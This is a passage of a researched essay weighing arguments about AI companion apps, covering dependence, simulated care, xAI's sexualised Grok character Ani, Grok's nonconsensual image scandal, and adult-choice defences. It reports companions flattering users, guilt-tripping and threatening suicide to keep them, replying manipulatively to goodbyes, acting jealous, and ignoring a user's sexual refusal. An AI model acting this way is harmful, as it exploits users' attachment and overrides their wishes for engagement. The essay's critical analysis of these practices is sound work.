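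Companions also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering their users. When one woman told her companion that she gave up easily, it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, found a similar link in a survey of 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25. They asked how 15 design features affected people's use, and only validation clearly separated those who called themselves dependent from the rest. The survey can't show whether validation led to dependence, because people who already rely on a chatbot for reassurance may be more likely to notice when it provides some.

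Some characters claim to have needs of their own. When a man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had come for sympathy, but he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him, and said it didn't believe her when she swore that she did.

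Jealousy works in a similar way. One Character.AI user mentioned her real boyfriend to her companion, which demanded to know why she had another man. She began calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend", which got a slightly better response. When she travelled to see him, the app sent her notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

Besides sending notifications to bring users back to the app, companions keep them there by constantly asking questions. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every exchange by asking for more. When one man told his Grok companion that he felt better, it asked a string of further questions about his feelings. The leaked instructions for another Grok character, a conspiracy theorist, included keeping people engaged with follow-up questions, which is some evidence that Grok's questioning is intentional.

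Intent is much harder to establish in other cases. The companion that expressed worry about losing the tired student ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a romantic partner. Language models learn from many love stories, so one may act like a needy lover simply because the user has started a romance. In another case, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She was too frightened to try an AI relationship again. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill man in a novel the woman didn't know. Character.AI could fairly be blamed for letting the character threaten her, though nobody at the company wrote the threat.

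A company can also create clingy characters without intending to. If it adjusts a model according to users' ratings or the length of their chats, lines that keep people talking will become more common, whatever the reason they work. Chen and Hiniker's term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" covers this possibility. It refers to interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that people act for the product's benefit rather than their own. The practice is older than chatbots. Chen and Hiniker mention Match Group, a dating company that used "someone likes you" teasers to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and later became subject to a US Federal Trade Commission order on deceptive advertising.

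### What happens when a user says goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two people then independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

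Researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which has a mental health focus. Flourish supports the critics' case because it shows that a companion app doesn't have to be manipulative.

The average depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common type was a reply suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite host might also say to a guest. If these replies aren't counted as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still are.

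The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the experiment, then choose a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
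|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
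| Claim of being hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. In another 3%, the companion simply ignored the goodbye.)

All five replies kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The researchers' headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the time people stayed.

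Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, so the results don't support the defence that they liked Jessie's warmth. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and with the other replies people often wrote back because they were annoyed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were just being polite to the program.

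Another reply is that novels and games hold people's attention too. A cliffhanger works much like a companion's "one more thing", and readers rarely call it manipulation. Both hold attention through curiosity, but a novel can't detect that its reader is about to stop, and it doesn't claim that stopping will hurt it. Games that punish players for missing a day are closer to AI companions. If the critics are right about companions, they should probably object to those games as well.

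Competition between apps may not solve the problem, because users may reject apps that use crude tactics but stay with those that use the most effective one. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react to the app. Replies that tried to restrain the user or claimed to be hurt made people more likely to say they would quit and warn others. The "one more thing" reply, which appeals to curiosity, had no measurable effect on these intentions, although it had kept people longest. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who notice the manipulation.

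None of this shows that companions make people dependent. The participants were paid strangers who met Jessie once, and the tactic worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't rely on attachment. Outside the experiment, apps often have no chance to use it, because only about a quarter of users on three apps the researchers checked said goodbye before leaving. The study is good evidence that popular companions manipulate people who try to leave. It is weak evidence that anyone planned this, since De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these replies, whether training produced them by accident, and whether designers even know about them.

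### What counts as emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional stability so heavily that its absence causes distress or its use displaces other parts of life. Frequent use alone isn't dependence. A retired man who tells Replika about his day every evening has a habit. If he would be sad to lose Replika, he is also attached to it, as people are to pets and old houses. He is dependent if he can't calm down without it after a difficult phone call, or if he has stopped going to his club because he would rather stay in and talk to it.

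People often use the word "dependence" differently. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 young adults considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots. They typically used one several times a day, while the others did so several times a week, but session length didn't clearly differ. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, using it to save time, and relying on it for learning, decisions and sometimes emotional support.

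Yet most of the 74 rejected the statement "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", and the typical answer was the strongest disagreement available. Only five used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. Most seem to have meant something like being unable to start an essay without ChatGPT. A few came closer to emotional dependence, such as one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. A survey that only asks people whether they depend on AI will therefore count many who are not emotionally dependent.

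The finding about sessions is also relevant to California's law, which requires reminders for minors every three hours. A teenager who opens an app 30 times a day for five minutes each time might never see one.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish how a person relies on a companion from how that reliance affects them in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They applied it to 114 conversation histories donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were only storytelling. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and some harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5%.

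The 63.2% includes mild behaviours, so it is not the share of users who are dependent. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one person was counted for asking it about its "life as a spy". Telling it about one's private life also counted. Stronger signs were much rarer. Users sought comfort from the AI itself in 16 histories, said they had no need to talk to other people in five, and returned compulsively in one. Heavy reliance in this sample was concentrated in a few intense relationships, with five histories containing 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

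Some users have been hurt because a chatbot was inept or harsh, rather than too warm, as critics describe. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. A woman who confided in a Character.AI companion about her boyfriend felt that it was blaming her. The critics' account better fits another user, who felt guilty for not spending enough time with her companion, though she also credited it with keeping her alive.

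People who volunteer their private chats are unlikely to be typical, and a transcript can't show what someone's life would have been like without the app. Researchers need trials to find out whether companions cause dependence, but trials so far have looked mostly at loneliness.

### Whether simulated care is counterfeit

Some critics would object to AI companions even if nobody became dependent on them. They consider a program's "I missed you" false, because nobody missed the user. The user may still feel better, just as a father might take real comfort from letters a neighbour forged in his son's name. But the father is wrong to think he has heard from his son.

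Pope Leo XIV has made this argument repeatedly. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message dated 24 January, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that chatbots simulate a relationship by imitating human feelings, which can be entertaining but is also deceptive, especially for vulnerable people. He warned that because they are "excessively 'affectionate'" and always present, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He called for regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots.

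Leo concedes more in his encyclical of May 2026, a more authoritative kind of papal document. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he accepts that imitated empathy, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". But he goes on to say that simulated words "do not build genuine relationships, but only their appearance". His reason, quoted by Global Sisters Report, is that AI systems have no experiences and so do not know "from within" what love or friendship mean.

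Turkle has also criticised the illusion of companionship, notably in her 2011 book *Alone Together*. In the recordings Karpas plays, however, Turkle treats whether a machine really understands as the wrong question, since people "experience themselves as in a relationship" either way. Unlike Leo's, her criticism doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Anyone who thinks an AI might one day have feelings could accept Leo's argument about today's chatbots without extending it to all future ones.

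Most users don't seem to be fooled by their companions. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, told Karpas that very few people fail to realise they are talking to an AI. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants sent his companion photographs of his terrible staff meals, and she said she wished she could cook for him. He was deeply moved, though he said they both knew she was virtual. Her reply seems no more deceptive than a play that makes its audience cry. But the line between fiction and reality isn't always so clear to users. A woman in the same study asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

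Leo also objects that companions surround people with "a world of mirrors" and deprive them of others who are different from themselves. According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), the encyclical warns that people might lose the desire to seek out others at all. Unlike the charge of counterfeit care, this is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could show it to be wrong. The image of a mirror fits the flattering companions well, but not the jealous boyfriend who blocks his girlfriend until she pays for more messages. He creates plenty of friction, but not the kind that would teach anyone how to get on with people.

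It is also unclear how much a relationship loses by being one-sided. Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots (with Claire Boine)* (2026) raises the question of whether a relationship needs reciprocity to be genuine, and how attachment to an AI differs from attachment to a fictional character. People talk to their dead husbands and wives, and few would call the comfort worthless because nobody answers. An AI companion does answer, and a company decides what it says. Replika markets its product as offering "friendship" or a "relationship". A company that accepted Leo's point could still sell a warm character to talk to, but it would have to stop the character from saying it had missed anyone.

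## The case against sexualised AI characters

The objections to dependence and simulated care apply even to text-only companions. Sexualised characters attract further objections, and much of the recent argument concerns Ani, the anime girlfriend that xAI added to Grok in July 2025. Ani is supposedly 22 and has blonde pigtails, a short black dress and fishnet stockings.

### Ani and the reaction to it

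Ani dances on the user's screen to soft jazz while it talks. Users speak or type to it, choose its clothes and hairstyle, and can tell it to spin or jump. They earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes, and the character becomes more sexual as they move up levels, according to Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (New York Times, 2025). An enthusiast's guide, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, says that lingerie becomes available on request at level 5. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that "streaks" of regular use also unlocked clothes, and that the app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios.

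The Washington Post obtained Ani's instructions from Grok's website. They show that the company intended the character to be clingy, which outsiders can't tell about most such companions. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, quote lines such as "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS". MediaPost adds that the instructions called the character "codependent" and told it to "be explicit and initiate".

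Reactions at the launch were mixed. The Daily Dot reported that some people thought the characters came from a teenage gamer's dream, or nightmare. In *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, a Tom's Guide reviewer found Ani "incredibly uncomfortable from start to finish", but also among the most impressive talking avatars he had seen. He found that Ani would discuss anything, including its favourite Teletubbies, if he ignored the flirting for long enough.

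Campaigners were much more hostile. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US group that opposes pornography, had an employee try the app. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend* that, with little prompting, Ani described itself as a child and said that being choked aroused it, before the employee had switched on the sexual mode. NCOSE demanded that the company remove the character, the Christian Post reported. Parents' advocates mainly objected that children could reach Ani through an app that the stores rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

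Some users liked Ani. Diego Garrido, who talked to it every day, told Conger he wanted to help Musk "bring this bot to life". Carlos, a married man who had been chatting with it four or five times a day, came to regret the sexual conversations and told Ani he wanted them to stop. He said it swore at him and became jealous. He deleted his chat history.

xAI said very little in reply. It didn't answer the New York Times's questions about safeguards, or a detailed request for comment from the Washington Post. Musk posted a clip of Ani dancing in underwear and predicted that AI companions would raise the birth rate, having said that they would strengthen people's real-world connections. Grok itself told Euronews that the sexual mode required age authentication, but a chatbot's account of its own safeguards isn't a commitment from the company.

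Within days of the launch, Musk announced a male character, Valentine, who has shaggy hair and a vaguely British accent. Users told Conger that Valentine was slower than Ani to bring up sex and talked more about his travels. By late February 2026, Grok offered Ani, Valentine, a second female character called Mika, and a red panda in polite and foul-mouthed versions. SpaceX bought xAI that month and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Apple's new 18+ rating for romantic or sexual companion apps would presumably apply to Grok if it still offers characters like Ani.

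### Women as compliant objects

Objectification means treating a person as a thing for use, without regard to that person's own wishes. Ani is already a thing, so nobody can wrong it in this way. The argument has to be about women, and it needs three premises:

- Ani depicts a woman.
- The depiction presents her as something that exists for the user's pleasure.
- Depictions like this lead people to treat real women as objects.

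The second premise has good support. Users dress the character, make it spin and earn the right to see it in lingerie. xAI also advertised for an engineer to work on "waifus", fans' slang for fictional characters they treat as wives or girlfriends.

But Ani doesn't simply comply. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's 1995 article "Objectification" lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing, including using them as a tool, denying that they have feelings and treating them as inert. The first fits Ani much better than the other two. Ani has a small dog called Dominus, likes indie music and shouts expletives at rude users. A defender could fairly say that this is more personality than a pin-up has. A critic could reply that the personality mostly serves to get more of the user's attention, since Carlos found Ani defiant only when he tried to withdraw.

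Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist at De Montfort University, made a related case against physical sex robots and launched a campaign against them in 2015. In "The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'", published that year, she compared their use to prostitution, where the buyer's wishes count and the seller's are ignored. She was replying to David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots*, which had used people's reasons for paying for sex to explain why they might want robots. Richardson expected sex robots to reinforce the idea that a body is something to buy, though some people hoped they would reduce demand for prostitution.

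The asymmetry she described is just as clear with Ani, since only the user has wishes to satisfy. But a prostitute has wishes that the buyer can ignore, whereas Ani has none. The comparison therefore holds only if users get used to a one-sided relationship and then expect one from women. Anyone who thinks sex work can be a fair exchange will also see less wrong with the relationship that Ani supposedly copies.

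### A partner who cannot refuse

Another argument is that people having sex should notice whether a partner is willing and stop if they aren't, and a character that always agrees gives users no practice in this. It also rewards users who never check. If they take that habit into relationships with people, their partners will suffer. The legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu made a similar argument about robots in 2012, in "Sex Robots and Roboticization of Consent".

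The ethicist Aaron Rabinowitz makes a broader version of the argument in his article for The Skeptic, *There are serious ethical implications to sexualising AI chatbots*. He thinks relationships with AI are unavoidably one-sided and so likely to encourage bad habits, whether or not the AI is a person. He thinks these habits also harm the user by making it harder to live well. He calls this plausible but not proven, and warns against choosing only the studies that suit one's argument.

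One objection is that a vibrator can't refuse any more than Ani can, yet few people think it teaches contempt for consent. The best answer is that a vibrator doesn't imitate a partner. Ani speaks, reacts and appears to want things, so using it resembles the situation in which consent matters. If that is right, critics should worry more about a character's realistic voice and good memory than about how it is dressed.

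Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi, told Conger, "You can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app". This is an advantage for someone who is nervous about sex or has had a violent partner, but it doesn't answer the argument about whether users learn to respect someone else's refusal.

Some companions ignore the user's refusal. *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (2025) quotes a user who kept saying "no" to a chatbot that carried on being sexual. The quotation comes from research by Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues on sexual harassment by a companion chatbot. This harm is easier to establish than the claim that companions teach bad habits, because it falls on the user and critics don't have to show that behaviour carries over to other people. It is also easier to fix, since a company can make its characters stop when told to.

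The argument that sexualised AI characters teach users bad habits fails if users treat characters and people differently, as most players of violent games seem to. Experiments can test whether the way users treat characters affects how they treat people.

### Arousal as a way to sell attachment

Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, sees Ani as part of a "race to intimacy" between AI companies, which know that "emotional attachment means more engagement and more market share". On this view, the problem is that Ani ties sex to emotional attachment. Unlike viewers of ordinary pornography, users who want to see Ani undress must first spend time talking to it, and they earn points by confiding in it. By the time they reach level 5, they may have a relationship they weren't looking for.

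This argument has the best documentary evidence of the four, because the levels and the instructions are both on record. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Another companion's instructions were to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now".

Whether the method works is less clear. Herald Business summarised a June 2026 report by The Information in which two former xAI employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic was sexual. That traffic included pornographic images and videos, which people can enjoy without becoming attached to anyone, so the figure is some evidence that sex attracts users to Grok but not that it makes them fond of Ani. Vivian, the most attached user in Conger's report, preferred Valentine, the less sexual character.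 She talked to him every day, sometimes for hours, and said she had become happier and started writing poetry again.

Ani's levels differ from human courtship, although a defender might point out that courtship also puts conversation before sex. A date who wants to talk first usually wants to know the other person, whereas the levels serve a company that wants people to use Ani more. xAI could meet this objection by removing the points, streaks and notifications and letting adults see the lingerie on the first day, but that would not satisfy critics who think that Ani demeans women.

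### What the design expresses

Some critics think Ani is wrong even if it changes nobody's behaviour. They argue that its design expresses the idea that women exist to please men, and that it is wrong to make things that express contempt for a group. Similarly, a shop that sold dartboards printed with caricatures of a local minority would insult those people even if no customer ever mistreated one of them. The critics' first claim is about what Ani means, and their second is a moral claim that no measurement of users could refute.

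In "The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate" (2017), John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, found that critics of sex robots usually claim that the robots symbolise something objectionable about sex and that this symbolism will have bad consequences. Danaher thought both claims were weaker than they look. Designers can change how a robot looks and behaves, so the objectionable symbolism isn't essential to the technology. A symbol's meaning also varies between cultures and over time. He expected the consequences to be as hard to settle as the effects of pornography.

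Danaher's point about symbolism is an argument against banning all sexualised characters, but it is a weaker defence of Ani, because designers who can remove an insulting message can also be blamed for leaving it in. In later work, he proposed building better sex robots, with feminist pornography as a model. A comparable AI character might have an ordinary body, interests that don't revolve around the user, and no jealousy.

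Critics who object only to what Ani expresses still have to show that their reading of the character is right. Anime fans may see a familiar comic type, and others may see a silly toy. xAI's use of the word "waifu" supports the critics, because it suggests that the company was offering a made-to-order girlfriend.

### Religious and conservative objections

Religious conservatives often reach the same conclusion as feminists for different reasons. The conservative Christian group Focus on the Family attacked Ani in the Daily Citizen article *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*, stressing that children could use it. NCOSE, which grew out of a campaign clergy founded in 1962, now also uses the feminist language of objectification. In *X’s Track Record of Perpetuating Sexual Exploitation* (July 2025), it opposed Musk's plan for a children's app, Baby Grok, partly because of Ani.

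In traditional Christian teaching, sex belongs in marriage, and deliberately cultivating lust is wrong even in private. The Catechism of the Catholic Church condemns pornography for taking "real or simulated" sexual acts out of the intimacy between partners. This objection would apply just as much to a male character, or to a female character who treated the user as an equal, because it doesn't depend on Ani harming or insulting women.

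Feminists and conservative Christians object to different things. Many feminists would find little wrong with an AI lover who had her own opinions and career and sometimes turned the user down. A conservative Christian would still object if the user were married, perhaps more strongly because the relationship resembled a real affair. The objection to lust wouldn't apply to a modestly dressed AI housewife who never talked about sex and obeyed every order, but many feminists would dislike her at least as much as Ani. Feminists also disagree among themselves, since some defend pornography that women make on their own terms.

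Conservatives also fear that AI partners will discourage people from marrying and having children. Musk worries about falling birth rates too, but he expects AI companions to increase them. Both are predictions about behaviour, and a moral objection to lust isn't evidence for the conservative one.

### Four hard cases

Changing one feature of Ani at a time shows how much each argument depends on that feature.

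| Character | Presents women as objects | Teaches disregard of consent | Uses arousal to sell attachment | Expresses contempt for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man made for women | No | Yes, if he never refuses | Yes, if sex is a reward for use | No |
| A woman written to refuse | Less | Depends on whether refusal is final | Possibly more | Depends on the story |
| A non-human | Usually not | Yes, if it talks like a partner | Yes, if sex is a reward for use | Usually not |
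| Erotic fiction, no avatar | Depends on the text | Weakly | Weakly | Depends on the text |

Anyone who objects to objectification as such has reason to object to Valentine too, because he is as much a made-to-order partner as Ani. Richardson's comparison with prostitution also applies to him, since it concerns buyers and sellers of either sex. Critics who object only to Ani can argue that women already face far more sexual harassment and violence than men. This is a reasonable position, but it means that whether Ani is wrong depends on social conditions that could change.

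Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in "Robots, Rape, and Representation" (2017) that giving robots the ability to refuse sex seems to solve the problem of consent but creates a new one, because some users will force the robot and so act out a rape. A robot that can't refuse may present women as always willing. A chatbot character that says no can avoid the first problem because, unlike with a physical robot, the software can end the scene.

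A character that refuses a request but gives in when the user persists would be worse than one that never refuses. Ani's levels already come close to this, since the lingerie unlocks at level 5. A user could learn to treat a refusal as a sign that they need more points.

Grok's polite red panda, Good Rudi, is meant for children, but NCOSE (2026) found that it could have sexually explicit conversations. Common Sense Media found that in long chats the character began replying in the adult characters' voices. The obvious problem is that children were using it, and people can object to that without a theory about the portrayal of women. If only adults used it, many people would find a sexual red panda strange or disgusting, but the objectification argument would barely apply.

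Erotic fiction is the hardest case for the argument from expression. A novel can have a heroine who never refuses, and many such novels have mostly female readers. The text erotica that OpenAI said it would allow for verified adults could have the same kind of heroine. Critics must either condemn these stories too or explain what an avatar adds. The most promising answer is that a novel's reader reads about a character obeying someone else, while Ani's user gives the orders and sees a body carry them out.

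### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, many people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. One researcher found that sexualised content made up 85% of Grok's images (Fortune, 2026). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that users had made explicit images from her photographs, including some that showed her as a minor.

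These images have victims in a way that Ani doesn't. Fedorczyk explains in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that the people shown never consented and suffer humiliation and damage to their reputations. The images can rarely be removed completely, and the threat of them discourages other women from taking part online. This objection doesn't depend on what the images teach viewers or on a disputed interpretation of them.

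Someone can therefore defend Ani and condemn the images without contradiction. Musk drew a similar line when he said Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". Critics of Ani can't prove their case by pointing to the scandal. Common Sense Media says the images fit with xAI's decision to add sexual companions, which is fair as a comment on the company's attitude to safeguards but doesn't show that a fictional character wrongs anyone.

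Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images made with AI. Virginia claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote Grok and then misled the public about their attempts to fix the problem (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). SpaceX Super Intelligence says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

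Some characters fall between the two categories. A user who gives a companion a former girlfriend's name, face and habits has made a sexual imitation of a real person, even if nobody else sees it. A fictional character presented as a child depicts no real child, but English law, for example, bans possessing some sexual drawings of children.

Ani may be partly based on real people. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that xAI required staff to provide their faces and voices to train the character and to let the company use them commercially with no time limit. Some of the women worried about how xAI would use the recordings, but taking part was a condition of the job.

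## The case for adult choice and for the benefits users report

Defenders of AI companions argue that talking privately to a fictional character is an adult's own choice, and that it often benefits the adult. These two claims need different support, since people may have a right to use a companion even if it doesn't benefit them.

### The liberty argument

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others. People may try to persuade an adult to act for his own good, but they may not force him. On this view, a man's time with an AI girlfriend is his own business, as his novels and fantasies are, even if his neighbours find it sad. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) quote a retired man who makes the same point: "I can do whatever I damn well please."

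Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known corporate case for adult choice in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). He gave the company's internal slogan as "Treat our adult users like adults", and said this meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For example, ChatGPT wouldn't flirt much by default but should if an adult asked, while teenagers would get stricter rules.

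In October 2025, Altman applied the same principle to erotica for verified adults. He had already conceded that tighter rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its policy to age limits on R-rated films. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, adds that he promised OpenAI would respond differently to users in a mental-health crisis and help other users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

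The film comparison is a good argument for letting adults in and keeping children out. It is less useful for judging what adults then encounter, because a film ends after two hours and doesn't adapt to the person watching it. Altman's motives are also open to question. In August he had said he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar", and had talked about resisting things that would boost growth but conflict with the company's long-term goals. Even if his motive is commercial, his argument could still be right.

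Mill's principle allows objections based on harm to others. A commenter replying to *In defense of chatbot romance* on the forum LessWrong predicted that mass use would leave fewer people looking for human partners. *AI romantic partners will harm society*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for swift regulation before the business grows too large to control. A defender can answer that nobody is obliged to date. Someone who chooses a chatbot over dating shrinks the dating pool no more than a contented bachelor does, and few people would say the bachelor harms anyone. The answer would be different if AI companions made people treat their human partners worse.

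### Whether a program can be a friend

The philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, of the University of Waikato in New Zealand, disagree with the view that an AI companion is a poor choice, which even someone who accepts the liberty argument can hold. Their *Can we be friends with AI?* (2023) defines friendship as a relationship in which the parties have positive intentions toward each other and a clear majority of their interactions are rewarding.

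Their definition doesn't require feelings. They point out that people with depersonalisation disorder may feel no affection for their friends but still understand what those friendships are worth and act to keep them. A calm friend may also help a grieving person more than one overcome with sympathy. If they are right, Pope Leo's objection that AI has never experienced love doesn't settle whether it can be a friend. A program would need only a reliable aim of doing its user good, which a developer could give it.

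This defence depends heavily on what developers do. Munn and Weijers say that a con artist who befriends someone to exploit them isn't a friend, even if he feels guilty. By the same reasoning, a companion whose maker designed it to prolong conversations might not be a friend either. They also take it as a good sign that people keep paying for a chatbot, but people can keep paying for things that harm them, such as slot machines.

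Kaj Sotala, who discloses working for a company that makes coaching chatbots, argues in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023) that a chatbot can help without being a friend, because a good listener mostly helps the speaker put thoughts into words. A diary can do that without understanding anything. Sotala also compares emotional needs to hunger, and suggests that people who have had some support elsewhere may be more patient with other people's faults and less afraid of rejection, so a companion could make them better at human relationships. One Replika user, Scott, said the support he got from his companion made him want to treat his wife the same way.

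The comparison with hunger can equally support the opposite prediction, because a snack can spoil someone's dinner. Researchers have to find out which effect is more common. Some trials have found short-term relief from loneliness.

### The people with most to gain

Munn and Weijers are thinking of people who may have no one else for company: the housebound, people in remote places, people with severe disfigurements, and those whom shyness or past abuse has made wary of others. Critics, by contrast, tend to compare an AI companion with a good friend.

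Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works long hours, and family and friends in another country. She told Tait (*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, 2026) that her options were "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot". Rob began his AI relationship while caring for two sick relatives. He said he would have accepted a good friend's offer to talk over lunch, but "that wasn't available to me as an option".

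Some people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) said an AI partner satisfied them more than human relationships did. Two participants in Wang's *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) said their AI relationships didn't interfere with their marriage or dating.

This doesn't show that a chatbot is the best help for someone like Vera, and a local support group might do more for her. That is a reason to set up a group. Until one exists, taking away the chatbot would leave her with only the dogs.

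### What 1,506 Reddit posts can show

The largest collection of such accounts comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members. They used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 to sort the posts by features such as how a relationship began and the benefits or harms the writer described.

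Most posts didn't say how the relationship with the AI began. In 10.2% of posts, the writer had started using AI for something else, most often work or another practical task, and in 6.5% the writer had gone looking for a companion. Unplanned starts therefore made up about 61% of the posts that said how the relationship began.

| Benefit described | Share of posts | Harm or concern described | Share of posts |
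|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Support at any hour | 11.9% | Confusion about reality | 4.6% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% | Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% | Manipulation by companies | 2.3% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% | Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

One writer with borderline personality disorder said that constantly watching for insults made talking to people exhausting. With the companion Solin, "my brain is completely still", and the writer had more energy left for human friends. Another was gradually cutting down on alcohol with a companion's help. Overall, 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% a clear net harm.

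The researchers found no mention of harm in 71.0% of posts. At one point they describe these posts as reporting no negative effects, which is a much stronger claim. About a fifth of the discussion on the forum consisted of couple pictures and similar images, and people posting those have no particular reason to bring up harms such as addiction.

Some of the harms are also matters of judgement. The researchers counted avoiding real relationships as a harm, but the woman in their example was describing a choice when she compared human men to a gas-station hotdog and wrote, "I deserve better." When the researchers sorted the posts again with GPT-5-nano, the two models' results matched only moderately, so the smallest percentages are especially uncertain.

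A bigger limitation is that a supporters' forum can't show how common any experience is among users in general. Suppose 1,000 people try an AI partner, and half are glad they did and half regret it. If one in ten of those who are glad posts on the forum, but only one in a hundred of those who regret it does, 50 of the 55 people posting will be glad. That is 91% of the forum, compared with 50% of all users.

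Several features of this forum could distort the picture in that way. It exists to support people in AI relationships, those who give up on a companion tend to leave, and the researchers could collect only posts that ranked highly with other members. One enthusiast can also write many posts. It is therefore a mistake for critics to say that 9.5% of users are addicted, or for defenders to say that 71% come to no harm. The posts are good evidence that some people experience each of these things, often in the same relationship.

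### How people hold on to a companion

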